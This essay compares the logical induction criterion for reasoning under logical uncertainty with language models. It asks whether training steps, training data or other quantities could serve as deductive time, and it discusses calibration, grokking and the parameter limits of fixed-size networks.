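# What counts as deductive time for a neural network reasoner

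## Logical induction and the parts of a neural network reasoner

Logical induction is a standard for judging how a reasoner assigns probabilities to mathematical and logical statements that it has not yet proved or refuted. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute introduced it in *Logical Induction* (2016). The standard applies to beliefs as they develop over an endless series of numbered days. Each day, a slow proof process produces more theorems, and the reasoner gets more time to think.

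Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, also produce probabilities for mathematical statements, but they have no day number. They have training steps, training text, a limit on how much text they can take in at once, and a variable amount of computation for each question. It is not obvious which of these, if any, could serve as the day number. This matters because nearly everything Garrabrant and colleagues prove concerns what happens as that number grows.

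### Uncertainty that only thinking can reduce

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from things already known, and thinking alone can reduce it. One example from the 2016 paper is the 87,653rd decimal digit of pi. Anyone who knows a method for computing pi already has all the information that determines this digit, so if she cannot say whether it is even or odd, it is because she has not done the computation. Garrabrant and colleagues contrast this with a computer whose program we know but whose input came from a coin toss we did not see, where no amount of thought will reveal how the coin landed.

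Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, a blog exposition of the paper, asks for the $10^{100}$th digit, which nobody has the resources to compute. Most people would give each of the ten possible digits a probability of about one tenth, which seems sensible even though nothing about the digit is random.

Ordinary probability theory rules out this answer. Its laws require that if $A$ implies $B$, then $B$ is at least as probable as $A$. Suppose the distant digit is a 7. Then "1+1=2" implies "the digit is a 7", because an implication with a true conclusion is true, and a reasoner who obeys the laws must be as sure of the digit as of 1+1=2. Yuan makes the point more generally. An assignment of probabilities is coherent if it obeys the laws of probability across all logically related sentences, so a coherent assignment gives equivalent statements equal probability. Given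 the axioms, every theorem is equivalent to a trivial truth, so every theorem gets probability 1 at once. Philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience.

*At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) concludes that there is still no computable probability function over the sentences of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, that tracks their logical structure in a natural way. Dropping every logical constraint would make such a function easy to compute, but would defeat the purpose of using a logical language. Garrabrant and colleagues judge an endless series of provisional probability functions rather than asking for a single finished one.

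### The definitions

A *deductive process* is a computable sequence of finite sets of sentences, $D_1 \subseteq D_2 \subseteq D_3 \subseteq \dots$, where $D_n$ is usually read as the set of theorems proven by day $n$. In the paper's canonical example, $D_n$ contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic provable in at most $n$ characters. Each set is finite because a finite alphabet yields only finitely many strings of at most $n$ characters. The sequence is computable because a program can check whether each string is a valid proof, and the sets are nested because a proof that fits into $n$ characters also fits into $n+1$.

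A *belief state* is a computable function $\mathbb{P}$ from sentences to rational numbers between 0 and 1 that is nonzero for only finitely many sentences. One can picture it as a finite list of sentences with a probability beside each, where every sentence off the list has probability 0. A *belief sequence* $\overline{\mathbb{P}} = (\mathbb{P}_1, \mathbb{P}_2, \dots)$ is a computable endless series of belief states, one per day. (The paper's more general term, "market", drops the requirement of a finite list.)

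Garrabrant and colleagues picture a spreadsheet with a row for every sentence, in which the reasoner fills in one column a day. They insist on written-out beliefs to separate what the reasoner believes today from what she could work out with more effort. For example, most people shown a long string "1+1+…+1 is even" have to stop and count the ones.

The probabilities also serve as prices. If $\mathbb{P}_n(\phi) = 0.75$, then on day $n$ the reasoner is willing to buy or sell, for 75 cents, a share that is worth 1 dollar if $\phi$ is true and nothing if it is false.

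A *trader* is a sequence $(T_1, T_2, \dots)$ in which $T_n$ is a trading strategy for day $n$. It has the form

$$T_n = \xi_1(\phi_1 - \phi_1^{*n}) + \dots + \xi_k(\phi_k - \phi_k^{*n}),$$

where $\phi_i^{*n}$ stands for the price of $\phi_i$ on day $n$, and $\xi_i$ is the number of shares to buy, negative for a sale. Each $\xi_i$ may depend on all prices up to and including day $n$, through a formula built from rational numbers, addition, multiplication, maxima and a restricted form of division. Suppose that $\phi$ costs 40 cents and $\psi$ costs 30. An order for three shares of $\phi$, paid for in part by the sale of two shares of $\psi$, costs 120 − 60 = 60 cents.

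The permitted formulas are all continuous, so a tiny change in price never makes an order jump from buying to selling. Without this restriction, a trader could buy the sentence "this sentence's price is below 50 cents" whenever its price was below 50 cents and sell it otherwise, which would leave no price at which the market could settle.

A trader is a betting plan. It is *efficient* if some program produces $T_n$ from $n$ in time polynomial in $n$, which means the program may run for longer each day as long as its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the day number $n$.

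*Exploitation* needs a way to value shares in sentences that nobody has settled. A world $\mathbb{W}$ assigns true or false to every sentence. It is consistent with $D_n$, in the sense that matters here, if it makes every sentence in $D_n$ true and treats "and", "or" and "not" correctly. Write $\mathcal{PC}(D_n)$ for the set of such worlds. A trader exploits $\overline{\mathbb{P}}$ relative to $\overline{D}$ if the set

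$$\left\{ \mathbb{W}\Big(\sum_{i \le n} T_i(\overline{\mathbb{P}})\Big) \;:\; n \ge 1,\ \mathbb{W} \in \mathcal{PC}(D_n) \right\}$$

is bounded below but not bounded above. In words: on every day, work out what the trader's accumulated cash and shares would be worth under each assignment of truth values that the theorems so far leave open. These are the trader's plausible net worths. If one fixed sum limits the losses over all days and all such assignments, while no sum limits the gains, the trader exploits the belief sequence. The abridged account by Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, puts it as holdings whose possible values grow unboundedly high without being unboundedly low.

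A belief sequence satisfies the *logical induction criterion*, relative to a deductive process, if no efficient trader exploits the sequence relative to that process. A sequence that satisfies the criterion is a *logical inductor*. In other words, no betting plan that runs in polynomial time can make unlimited plausible winnings against a logical inductor while risking only a limited sum.

### A market that prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents

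The paper illustrates exploitation with a market that prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents every day and a trader who buys one share each day. Let $t$ be the day the sentence first appears in the deductive process. Suppose its shortest proof takes 100 characters, so that $t = 100$ under the canonical process, and that no earlier set of theorems settles the sentence by propositional logic alone.

| Day | Paid so far (dollars) | Net worth if "1+1=2" is false | Net worth if "1+1=2" is true |
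|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | −0.50 | +0.50 |
| 2 | 1.00 | −1.00 | +1.00 |
| 99 | 49.50 | −49.50 | +49.50 |
| 100 (proof appears) | 50.00 | ruled out | +50.00 |
| 101 | 50.50 | ruled out | +50.50 |
| 102 | 51.00 | ruled out | +51.00 |
| 1,000 | 500.00 | ruled out | +500.00 |

Before the proof, some assignments consistent with the known theorems still make "1+1=2" false, and under those the trader has lost everything it paid. From day 100 on, every remaining assignment makes the sentence true, so each share bought for 50 cents is worth a dollar and the trader's net worth on day $n$ is $n/2$ dollars. Its net worth never falls below $-(t-1)/2$ dollars, here −49.50, and has no upper limit. The trader is also efficient, since it needs almost no computation to place its daily order, so the market fails the criterion.

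The trader counts as exploiting the market however large $t$ is. If the shortest proof took a billion characters, the trader would at one point face a plausible loss of almost 500 million dollars, but it would still count as exploiting the market because that loss is finite.

But if the axioms neither prove nor refute a sentence, the assignments that make it false are never ruled out. If a trader buys a share of that sentence every day at 50 cents, the trader's plausible losses grow by 50 cents a day without limit. The set of plausible net worths has no lower bound, so the trader does not exploit the market.

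A trader can also exploit a market that misprices a combination of unprovable sentences. In another of the paper's examples, the axioms prove "$\phi$ or $\psi$" but neither $\phi$ nor $\psi$. A trader buys ten shares of $\phi$ at 20 cents each and ten of $\psi$ at 30 cents each, for 5 dollars in all. Once "$\phi$ or $\psi$" appears among the theorems, at least one of the two sentences is true in every remaining assignment. The shares are then worth at least 10 dollars, a gain of at least 5, and a trader who can repeat the purchase indefinitely exploits the market. The criterion therefore constrains how the probabilities of different sentences relate to each other, as well as the probabilities of single theorems.

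### Existence, convergence and coherence in the limit

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for every deductive process there is a computable belief sequence that satisfies the logical induction criterion relative to that process. Very roughly, their algorithm combines a growing collection of traders into one and then finds prices at which the combined trader cannot profit.

The logical induction algorithm is computable, but Garrabrant and colleagues describe it as impractical. Arbital's *Logical Induction (incomplete)*, a guide to the paper, points out that "computable" here assumes a hypothetical computer with no fixed limit on memory or running time.

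Two further theorems describe where a logical inductor ends up. They assume a consistent theory, such as Peano arithmetic, and a deductive process that eventually rules out exactly the worlds inconsistent with it. The convergence theorem states that for every sentence $\phi$ the limit

$$\mathbb{P}_\infty(\phi) = \lim_{n \to \infty} \mathbb{P}_n(\phi)$$

exists: the probability of a given sentence does not swing back and forth forever. The limit coherence theorem states that these limiting values form a genuine probability distribution over the worlds consistent with the theory. Every theorem has limiting probability 1 and every refutable sentence 0. If the theory proves that $\phi$ and $\psi$ cannot both hold, then $\mathbb{P}_\infty(\phi \vee \psi) = \mathbb{P}_\infty(\phi) + \mathbb{P}_\infty(\psi)$. The logical omniscience that no limited reasoner can have on any given day comes back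 as a property of the limit.

Neither theorem specifies when a sentence's probability will settle. The Arbital guide notes that the probability may keep approaching its limiting value without ever reaching it.

### The parts of a language model

*The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) describes a language model as a function that takes a sequence of tokens, called the context, and returns a probability distribution over all possible next tokens. Tokens are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. A *forward pass* is one run of the network from input to output. The *context window* is the largest number of tokens the network can take as input at once.

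The network's *parameters*, typically billions of numbers, determine which function it computes. Developers set them by training the network on a *corpus*, a large collection of text. In one *training step*, the training program takes a batch of passages from the corpus, computes how much probability the network gave to each actual next token, and changes the parameters slightly to raise those probabilities. Later training often uses other material, such as problems with checkable answers and a reward for solving them, but it also makes small changes to the parameters. A *checkpoint* is a copy of the parameters saved at one point during training. A *frozen network* is one whose training is over and whose parameters no longer change.

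To write an answer, software runs a forward pass, picks a token from the output distribution, appends it to the context and repeats. Many current models generate a long stretch of working before the answer. These *reasoning tokens*, also known as chain of thought, become part of the context for every later forward pass, so after a thousand of them a frozen network can reach an answer it would have missed in a single pass. *Inference compute* is all the computation spent on a question after training, including reasoning tokens and repeated attempts.

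### Reading a probability off a model

A language model assigns probabilities to tokens, whereas a belief state assigns them to sentences. Researchers have several ways of deriving sentence probabilities from token probabilities, and the choice of method affects the result.

The most direct is to ask whether a sentence is true and look at the next token. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, takes a model's credence in a statement to be its normalised probability of an affirmative answer. With "yes" and "no" as the only answers that count,

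$$q(\phi) = \frac{p(\text{yes})}{p(\text{yes}) + p(\text{no})}.$$

If the network puts 0.30 on "yes", 0.10 on "no" and the rest on other tokens, then $q(\phi) = 0.75$.

The probability of an answer longer than one token is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the context and the tokens before it. Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, shows why the probability of a single phrase can mislead. In his medical illustration, one wording of a prompt gives "urgent review" a probability of 0.45 and "immediate escalation" 0.15, while another wording with the same information gives them 0.20 and 0.40. The most likely phrase changes, but the two phrases mean the same thing and their total is 0.60 with both wordings. That total is still a probability over language, and Dixon thinks it needs calibration against a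 separate standard before anyone treats it as a probability of the state of affairs.

One can also ask the model for a number. The prompts in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) request confidence on a scale from 0% to 100%, and the measurement is the probability of each possible percentage as the reply. *ConfTuner* (2025) does much the same in training: it takes the network's raw scores for the number tokens alone, exponentiates them and divides by their sum, so that they add up to 1. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) turns such a distribution into a single figure. After a prefix that ends in "0.", it reads the probabilities $P(d)$ of the ten digits and computes

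$$c = \sum_{d=0}^{9} P(d)\left(\frac{d}{10} + 0.05\right).$$

If a network assigns probability 0.6 to the digit 7 and 0.4 to the digit 8, its confidence is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.79.

Two other methods are more complicated. In sampling consensus, researchers ask the model the same question several times and measure the share of answers that agree. An internal probe is a small, separately trained classifier that uses the network's internal activity to estimate whether an answer is correct.

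These readings do not all measure the same quantity. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared stated confidence, sampling consensus and probes across 30 experimental conditions and found that they were not interchangeable. Stated confidence changed with the format of the request. Sampling consensus was the most informative single signal, but it required about ten times as much inference.

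Earlier comparisons also disagree about which confidence measure is best. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) recounts that Tian and colleagues found stated confidence better calibrated than probabilities estimated from samples, Ni and colleagues preferred token probabilities for less common questions, and Xiong and colleagues found that agreement among samples beat stated confidence. The ranking can depend on how one measures it, even when the answers stay the same.

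This matters for a theory built on prices. If a model gives one sentence different probabilities in two formats, a bettor can buy at the lower price and sell at the higher one. Dragonevskiy tested models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, and found bets across formats, and bets on statements together with their negations, that guaranteed a profit of up to 0.15 per unit staked.

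Dragonevskiy also argues that perfect training on text would not remove the gap between formats. Suppose a corpus has two equally prolific authors with recognisable styles, one of whom asserts $\phi$ while the other denies it. A network that reproduces the corpus exactly might give $\phi$ a probability of 0.6 after a question in the first author's style and 0.4 after one in the second's. These probabilities are correct within the corpus, because style is evidence of who is writing. But a user's choice of style is no evidence about $\phi$, and a trader who buys a contract on $\phi$ at 40 cents and sells it at 60 gains 20 cents whether or not $\phi$ is true.

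Any comparison with logical induction therefore has to fix the wording of the question and the rule for reading the answer. Once it does, a frozen network matches the definition of a belief state closely. This is a derivation from the definitions in *Logical Induction*, not a result stated there:

- Only finitely many sentences fit into the context window along with the question, and a convention can assign probability 0 to all the others.
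- Computers store probabilities as numbers of finite precision, which are rational.
- The forward pass is a computation, so the whole assignment is computable. (A reading that relies on random sampling needs a fixed random seed as well.)

A frozen network with a fixed reading rule thus supplies one belief state, a single column of the spreadsheet. The criterion applies only to an infinite sequence of belief states, which leaves two questions. The first is which quantity could number the columns, given that in logical induction the same number also indexes the theorems and limits the traders' running time. The candidates are training steps, data seen, context length, and reasoning tokens or other inference compute. The second is whether one fixed, finite network can satisfy or fail the criterion at all, since changing a belief sequence on finitely many days never changes whether it is a logical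 inductor.

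## Training steps as the measure of time

The obvious candidate for the day number is the count of training steps, because a training run already produces a numbered series of networks, each slightly different from the last.

With the question and the reading rule fixed, let $\theta_n$ be the parameters after $n$ training steps, and let $\mathbb{P}_n(\phi)$ be the probability of $\phi$ that the rule reads off the network with those parameters. Checkpoint $n$ is then the belief state of day $n$. If the developers fix the random seeds and the order of the data, the training program computes the whole sequence of belief states. Real training runs stop, so we also have to imagine that this run continues forever with a network of fixed size.

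In logical induction, the day number counts revisions of belief, marks when each theorem is proved, gives the reasoner more computing time for each new column of the spreadsheet, and limits the traders' running time. A training step counts revisions of belief by definition, but whether it marks when theorems are proved depends on what the corpus contains. For now, the canonical deductive process is adequate, with step $n$ in place of day $n$, because the criterion compares prices with theorems whether or not the network ever reads them.

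### The case for checkpoints

A training step revises all of the network's beliefs at once, because every answer comes from the same parameters. An update on a passage about prime numbers also slightly changes what the network would answer about triangles. In this respect, the network resembles the reasoner who fills in a whole new column each day.

Training also encourages accurate probabilities. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the actual next token, and its expected value is lowest when the network's probabilities match the true frequencies. If a word follows a phrase 70% of the time, the expected loss is about 0.61 for a network that gives the word a probability of 0.7, 0.69 for one that gives it 0.5 and 0.76 for one that gives it 0.9.

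Some evidence suggests that this carries over from tokens to answers. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) tested models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on four question-answering datasets. Base models, which have been through only the first stage of training on text, were well calibrated when they answered without writing out their reasoning, meaning that roughly 80% of the answers to which they gave an 80% probability were right. Even models of a billion parameters or fewer did well. But on two sets of mathematical problems, models that reasoned step by step before answering were poorly calibrated.

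The most interesting argument for checkpoints is that gradient descent, the rule behind each training step, shifts influence between predictors somewhat as a market shifts wealth between traders. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, a paper that Garrabrant and colleagues cite for their own reading of probabilities as prices, analysed a market where every trader stakes the fraction of her wealth that maximises its expected rate of growth. If trader $i$ has a share $w_i$ of all the wealth and gives an event probability $p_i$, the market price is the weighted average

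$$p = \sum_i w_i p_i .$$

Trader $i$'s wealth is multiplied by $p_i/p$ if the event happens and by $(1-p_i)/(1-p)$ if it doesn't. No trader changes her mind, so the price improves only because money moves to the traders who were right.

Now take a very simple learner that combines the same fixed predictors by the same formula and adjusts only the weights. If the event happens, its loss is $-\ln p$, and the derivative of the loss with respect to $w_i$ is $-p_i/p$. A gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ (the number that sets the size of the step) therefore adds $\eta\, p_i/p$ to each weight, after which the learner shifts the weights equally so that they again sum to 1. The market multiplies by the same ratio that gradient descent adds. This comparison is a derivation from the two update rules. With two predictors, equal starting weights and $\eta = 0.1$, it comes out as follows when the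 event happens:

| | Probability given | Weight before | Weight after market settlement | Weight after gradient step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor A | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Predictor B | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Combined probability | | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.63 |

Both methods come with a guarantee about *regret*, the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed alternative in hindsight. In the Kelly market, the regret against trader $i$ is at most $\ln(1/w_i)$, where $w_i$ is her starting share. With two equal traders that is 0.69, over any number of rounds and for any outcomes. For gradient descent, *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019), a textbook, gives the bound

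$$\text{regret}_T \le \tfrac{3}{2}\, G D \sqrt{T}$$

after $T$ rounds, where $G$ limits how steep the losses can be and $D$ is the greatest distance between two permitted settings of the weights. If $GD = 1$, the regret is at most 150 after 10,000 rounds and 1,500 after a million, so the average per round falls from 0.015 to 0.0015. As *Less Regret via Online Conditioning* (2010) points out, the average loss ends up as good as that of any fixed setting even if an adversary chooses the sequence.

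### Where the likeness to a market breaks

A learner with low average regret can still be exploited, because exploitation depends on a bettor's total winnings. In the proof by Beygelzimer and colleagues, a bettor who starts with wealth $w_i$ ends with $w_i e^{L - L_i}$, where $L$ is the market's total loss and $L_i$ is the bettor's. The exponent is the market's regret against that bettor. *Coin Betting and Parameter-Free Online Learning* (2016) uses the same connection in the other direction, to turn a limit on regret into a guaranteed minimum of wealth. A learner whose total regret is 150 after 10,000 rounds has an average regret of only 0.015 per round, yet a bettor could have multiplied her stake by $e^{150}$ without risking more than that stake. The square-root bound does not rule out such exploitation, though it also does not show that gradient descent incurs these losses.

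The logical induction algorithm meets a much stricter standard. Gradient descent corrects an error only after making it, but this algorithm works out the combined trader's order for day $n$ as a function of the prices, and then searches for prices at which that order gains at most $2^{-n}$ dollars in any world. The gains over all days sum to less than one dollar.

The textbook theorem also assumes that the loss is convex, meaning that a straight line between two points on its graph never runs below the graph. This holds for the simple learner above, whose predictors are fixed, but not for the loss of a deep network as a function of its parameters. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee about the training runs that produce language models.

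A deep network also does not contain traders with accounts. Gradient descent changes the predictors themselves, and it is unclear whether there are any ready-made ones for it to choose between. The lottery ticket hypothesis holds that a randomly initialised network already contains small subnetworks suited to the task. In the forum discussion *Updating the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, one participant calls it implausible that a circuit for recognising dogs, for example, exists before training, because the space of possible circuits is so enormous. Another replies that some subnetworks already do fairly well at the task at the start. Even if the second participant is right, the number of subnetworks is finite.

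The logical induction algorithm goes down an infinite list of all efficient traders and admits one more each day, so it eventually includes every efficient strategy for spotting the market's errors. Trader $k$ with a budget of $b$ dollars gets a weight of $2^{-k-b}$, which keeps the sum of the weights finite. A network of fixed size, by contrast, can only be compared with other settings of its own parameters.

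### What stays the same as the steps increase

A forward pass takes the same number of operations after a million training steps as after a thousand. But in logical induction the traders' time limits grow, so on late enough days they can run calculations that take far more operations than one forward pass.

I think many readers will feel that the best reply is that training is itself computation. Someone who has studied for years can answer in a second what a beginner could not answer in an hour, and a network might likewise do its thinking during training and store the results. *On the Computational Power of Online Gradient Descent* (2018) shows that, in principle, gradient descent making repeated passes over fixed data in a fixed order can perform very complicated calculations, even while its parameters seem, at a coarse scale, to be settling down. But the proof uses data built for the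 purpose, and we shouldn't expect ordinary text to program a network in this way.

Whatever a network works out during training also has to fit into its parameters. Seven billion parameters of 16 bits each hold 112 billion bits, or 14 gigabytes. That is plenty of room for general rules, such as the rule that a sum of ones is even if the number of ones is even, but little for a list of theorems that grows forever.

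This limit leads to a stronger conclusion, also derived from the published definitions and theorems. A network with finitely many parameters of finite precision has only finitely many possible settings, so an endless run of training moves it among finitely many belief states. Suppose the resulting sequence were a logical inductor over Peano arithmetic. By the convergence theorem, the probability of each sentence would approach a limit. Because each probability has only finitely many possible values, it would have to reach its limit and stay there. Only finitely many sentences fit into the context window, so after some day none of their probabilities would change, however long training continued.

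To meet the criterion, those constant beliefs would have to give every theorem probability 1, by the limit coherence theorem. But they give probability 0 to theorems too long for the context window. A trader who bought one share of such a theorem every day would pay nothing and would gain a dollar a day once the proof had appeared. So the checkpoints of a single fixed-size network trained forever fail the criterion.

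Every network with a fixed context window fails in this way, however well it is trained. Training steps therefore cannot serve as days in the full theory if nothing else grows with them. They might still do so over a limited period and for a limited set of sentences.

### Convergence without good beliefs

A logical inductor's probabilities converge because traders would profit from any that did not. If the price of a sentence kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy at 40, sell at 60 and repeat. Convergence is therefore a sign that no such opportunity remains.

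The beliefs of a network can converge for a duller reason. Developers usually reduce the learning rate over the course of training. Suppose they halve it every 1,000 steps, starting from $\eta_0$, and that no gradient is larger than $G$. The total distance that the parameters can ever travel is then at most

$$1000\,\eta_0 G \left(1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \dots\right) = 2000\,\eta_0 G,$$

so the parameters converge on any data whatever. They would converge on a corpus of false arithmetic, or in the middle of learning something true. A network that stopped with "1+1=2" at 50 cents would have perfectly stable beliefs and lose 50 cents a day to the trader from the earlier example.

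The step sizes in the schedule behind the regret bound shrink more slowly, in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$. Their sum has no limit, so the learner can always move as far as it needs to. With a constant learning rate, each new batch of text keeps moving the parameters, and the probabilities may never settle. Stable probabilities across late checkpoints are therefore weak evidence that a network has finished reasoning, unless one also knows the schedule.

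### Forgetting

A logical inductor keeps the patterns it has learned. The theorem that Garrabrant and colleagues call Persistence of Knowledge concerns a sequence of sentences $\phi_1, \phi_2, \dots$ and a sequence of probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$, both of which a program can generate in polynomial time. If the limiting probability of $\phi_n$ gets ever closer to $p_n$ as $n$ grows, then

$$\sup_{m \ge n} \left|\mathbb{P}_m(\phi_n) - p_n\right| \to 0 .$$

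In words, for large $n$ the probability of the $n$th sentence is near the right value from day $n$ onward. The theorem allows mistakes about early sentences and lapses of any finite length.

Gradient descent doesn't provide the same protection. An update reduces the loss on the current batch, but it may damage an answer that the network learned a million steps ago from text that no longer comes up. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, for example, compared three versions of one Mistral model with 7 billion parameters: the base model, one fine-tuned on instructions, and one trained further on people's preferences between answers. Base models in general were well calibrated, but the later training could destroy that calibration, so if training steps are counted as days, a network's probabilities can be worse on a later day.

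How much this counts against the proposal depends on whether the lapses go on forever. If a network forgets a theorem once and relearns it, traders make a limited profit, which does not violate the criterion. If it keeps forgetting and relearning the theorem forever, by a margin that does not shrink, a trader can exploit it by buying low and selling high. No finite run can show which would happen.

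### More steps on the same data

In an ordinary run, each step trains on a batch of $B$ fresh tokens, so $n$ steps use $nB$ tokens and the step count also measures the amount of data. To find out whether more steps have an effect without new data, one has to hold the corpus fixed and keep training.

The classic case is grokking. Power, Burda and colleagues (*Grokking*, 2022) trained networks on small datasets produced by simple algorithms. Some networks fitted their training examples perfectly while doing no better than chance on the rest, then reached perfect accuracy on those too after much more training. The smaller the dataset, the more training this took.

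The network received no new examples during the delay. This is the closest that training comes to reducing logical uncertainty by thought alone. The match is not exact, because the unseen answers do not strictly follow from the seen ones. There are many ways to fill the gaps in a table of sums, and the network has to find the intended rule.

In the preprint *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, Prakash and Martin (2026) ran two standard grokking experiments for much longer than usual. One trained a small network on a subset of MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. Accuracy on the training images began to climb at about 100 steps and levelled off between 10,000 and 100,000. Accuracy on the test images rose sharply after about 100,000 steps and peaked at a million. By ten million, the plotted test accuracy had fallen to 0.5, although the network still classified every training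 image correctly. The abstract calls this a return to chance, but guessing among ten digits would give 0.1. A small transformer trained on modular addition (arithmetic that wraps around, as on a clock) also lost its ability to generalise.

The MNIST collapse was smaller with weight decay, which constantly shrinks the parameters towards zero. The collapse happened on unchanged data, unlike an effect that *Grokking and Generalization Collapse* (2025) credits to Varma and colleagues, in which a network loses its general rule after retraining on a smaller dataset. If the result holds up, extra steps on fixed data can undo what earlier steps achieved, which is not how extra days of thought work for a logical inductor.

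The length of the delay also depends on the training settings. In *To Grok Grokking*, Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) proved that ridge regression, a simple form of linear prediction, goes through the whole cycle under gradient descent with weight decay: early overfitting, a long stretch of poor generalisation, and finally an error as small as one likes. They also showed that changing the settings can lengthen the delay or remove it. Two runs on the same data can therefore need very different numbers of steps to reach the same belief.

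Sometimes the improvement never comes. *Too Big to Think* (2025) trained a model of 10.63 million parameters on arithmetic for 1.5 million iterations. The model was nearly perfect on combinations it had seen but got none of 40 held-out combinations right. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) is sceptical about how widely grokking occurs. It notes that outside the original setting, researchers have produced grokking by starting from greatly enlarged parameters, which is a reason for caution about the image experiments.

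It is harder to tell whether language models grok. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) explains that most of them are trained on each passage only about once, so there is no long period of repetition in which a delay could appear. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) tested early checkpoints of three models, with 35, 60 and 130 million parameters, on five grammatical phenomena. It split the test items by how much related text the models had been trained on, and found that accuracy rose first on the items with more exposure and later on the others. But the models were training on new text throughout, so the delay cannot be attributed to the number of steps alone.

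Studies that train for repeated epochs, or passes over one corpus, come closer to a clean test. According to *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), Muennighoff and colleagues found that a few passes can reduce the loss almost as much as the same quantity of fresh text, but that the benefit of further passes then drops sharply. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) trained models for 100 epochs on each of five corpora, from 0.2 to 2 billion tokens, and compared them with a run on 200 billion fresh tokens. Its measure is the amount of fresh text that would give the same loss in one pass, divided by the corpus size. If repeated passes over a billion tokens gave the same loss as one pass over five billion fresh tokens, the value would be 5. Larger corpora benefited from more repetition, up to a point where this advantage levelled off.

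The loss can rise after too many passes over the corpus. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports this for 300-million-parameter models trained on a corpus of 200 million tokens. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) models repeated tokens as still helping but also adding an overfitting penalty that grows faster than linearly with the number of repeats. The penalty is steeper for larger models and smaller corpora.

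So a network does benefit from rereading, and for the first few passes this is comparable to thinking longer about what one already knows. After that the comparison fails. A deductive process may also stop adding theorems, but its traders still get more time each day, and the prices have to keep adjusting to their trades. These studies also measure loss on text in general, which may hide quite different changes in mathematical beliefs.

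### Mathematical beliefs across checkpoints

The direct test would be to measure the probabilities a model assigns to a fixed set of mathematical statements at every public checkpoint, and see whether they become better calibrated and more consistent with each other. No published study seems to have done this, though several have done parts of it.

*Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) treats calibration as a property of a series of checkpoints, which is the right approach here. It uses checkpoints of Olmo 3, at 7 and 32 billion parameters, and of Marin 8B. For Olmo, it works with checkpoints at 10, 20 and 30% of pretraining, then evaluates at 40, 50, 90 and 100%. However, its questions come from trivia and biomedical collections that test factual recall. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) uses over two thousand mathematical questions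 from three collections, but its five models are all fully trained.

*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) does combine mathematics with checkpoints. It fitted the success rates of the Pythia models on MATH, a set of competition problems, with the formula

$$-\log(\text{pass rate}) = E_0 + C_0\, C^{-\alpha},$$

where $C$ is the computation spent on pretraining and the fit covers about five orders of magnitude. This concerns how often the models answer correctly and leaves open how confident they are. The variable $C$ also mixes the size of the model with the number of steps and the amount of data. The fit supports the modest claim that mathematical ability improves with pretraining, and it cannot tell us which ingredient deserves the credit.

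The digits of pi illustrate the problem with measuring deductive time in training steps. A logical inductor can assign about 10% to "the $10^{100}$th digit of pi is a 7" for a very long time. On some finite day the deductive process settles the digit, and the probability then moves towards 0 or 1. A checkpoint could plausibly give the 10% estimate quite early in training, once the network has learned that the ten digits are about equally common. To then move towards 0 or 1 as the inductor does, the network would need either to find the digit in its training text or to calculate it within a single forward pass.

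The 87,653rd digit is easier, because a network can memorise it from a printed table. But a decimal digit takes about 3.3 bits, so the 14 gigabytes of parameters from the earlier example could hold at most about 34 billion digits, with no room for anything else. If a network never memorises the digit and stays at 10%, a trader can wait for the proof and then buy the correct digit every day at 10 cents, gaining 90 cents each time. Further training gives the network more chances to encounter the digit, but no more time to work it out when someone asks.

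## Training data as the growing stock of theorems

A training run supplies new text at almost every step, so one could count the data instead of the steps. But in logical induction, data and thinking are separate, because the deductive process supplies theorems and the reasoner does its own thinking about them. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the process to a community of mathematicians who submit machine-checked proofs to an official database, while the reasoner tries to predict which conjectures will end up there. In this analogy, the corpus corresponds to the database and the network to someone who reads it.

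The logical induction algorithm needs little information about the theorems it receives. Suppose a program lists the theorems of Peano arithmetic but replaces every basic sentence with a number. The algorithm is then told only, for example, that sentence 8517 is false and that at least one of sentences 92305 and 19666 is true. According to Garrabrant and colleagues, this is enough for it to develop accurate beliefs about arithmetic. A language model starts from a similar position, since its tokens are just numbers until training gives them a use.

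### A library with dates

Mathlib is such a database. It is the main public library for Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. Contributors add to mathlib in dated changes called commits. Let $D_n$ be the set of all statements whose proofs the library has accepted by day $n$. A model's *training cutoff* is the date after which its corpus contains no text. A model with its cutoff on day $n$ has been trained on at most $D_n$, so the cutoff gives the model a place in the sequence.

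Each $D_n$ is finite, as the definition requires. The definition also requires that no theorem ever leave the set. Mathlib's maintainers rename, rewrite and delete material, so successive versions of the library don't form a nested sequence, but the sets of everything accepted up to each point do.

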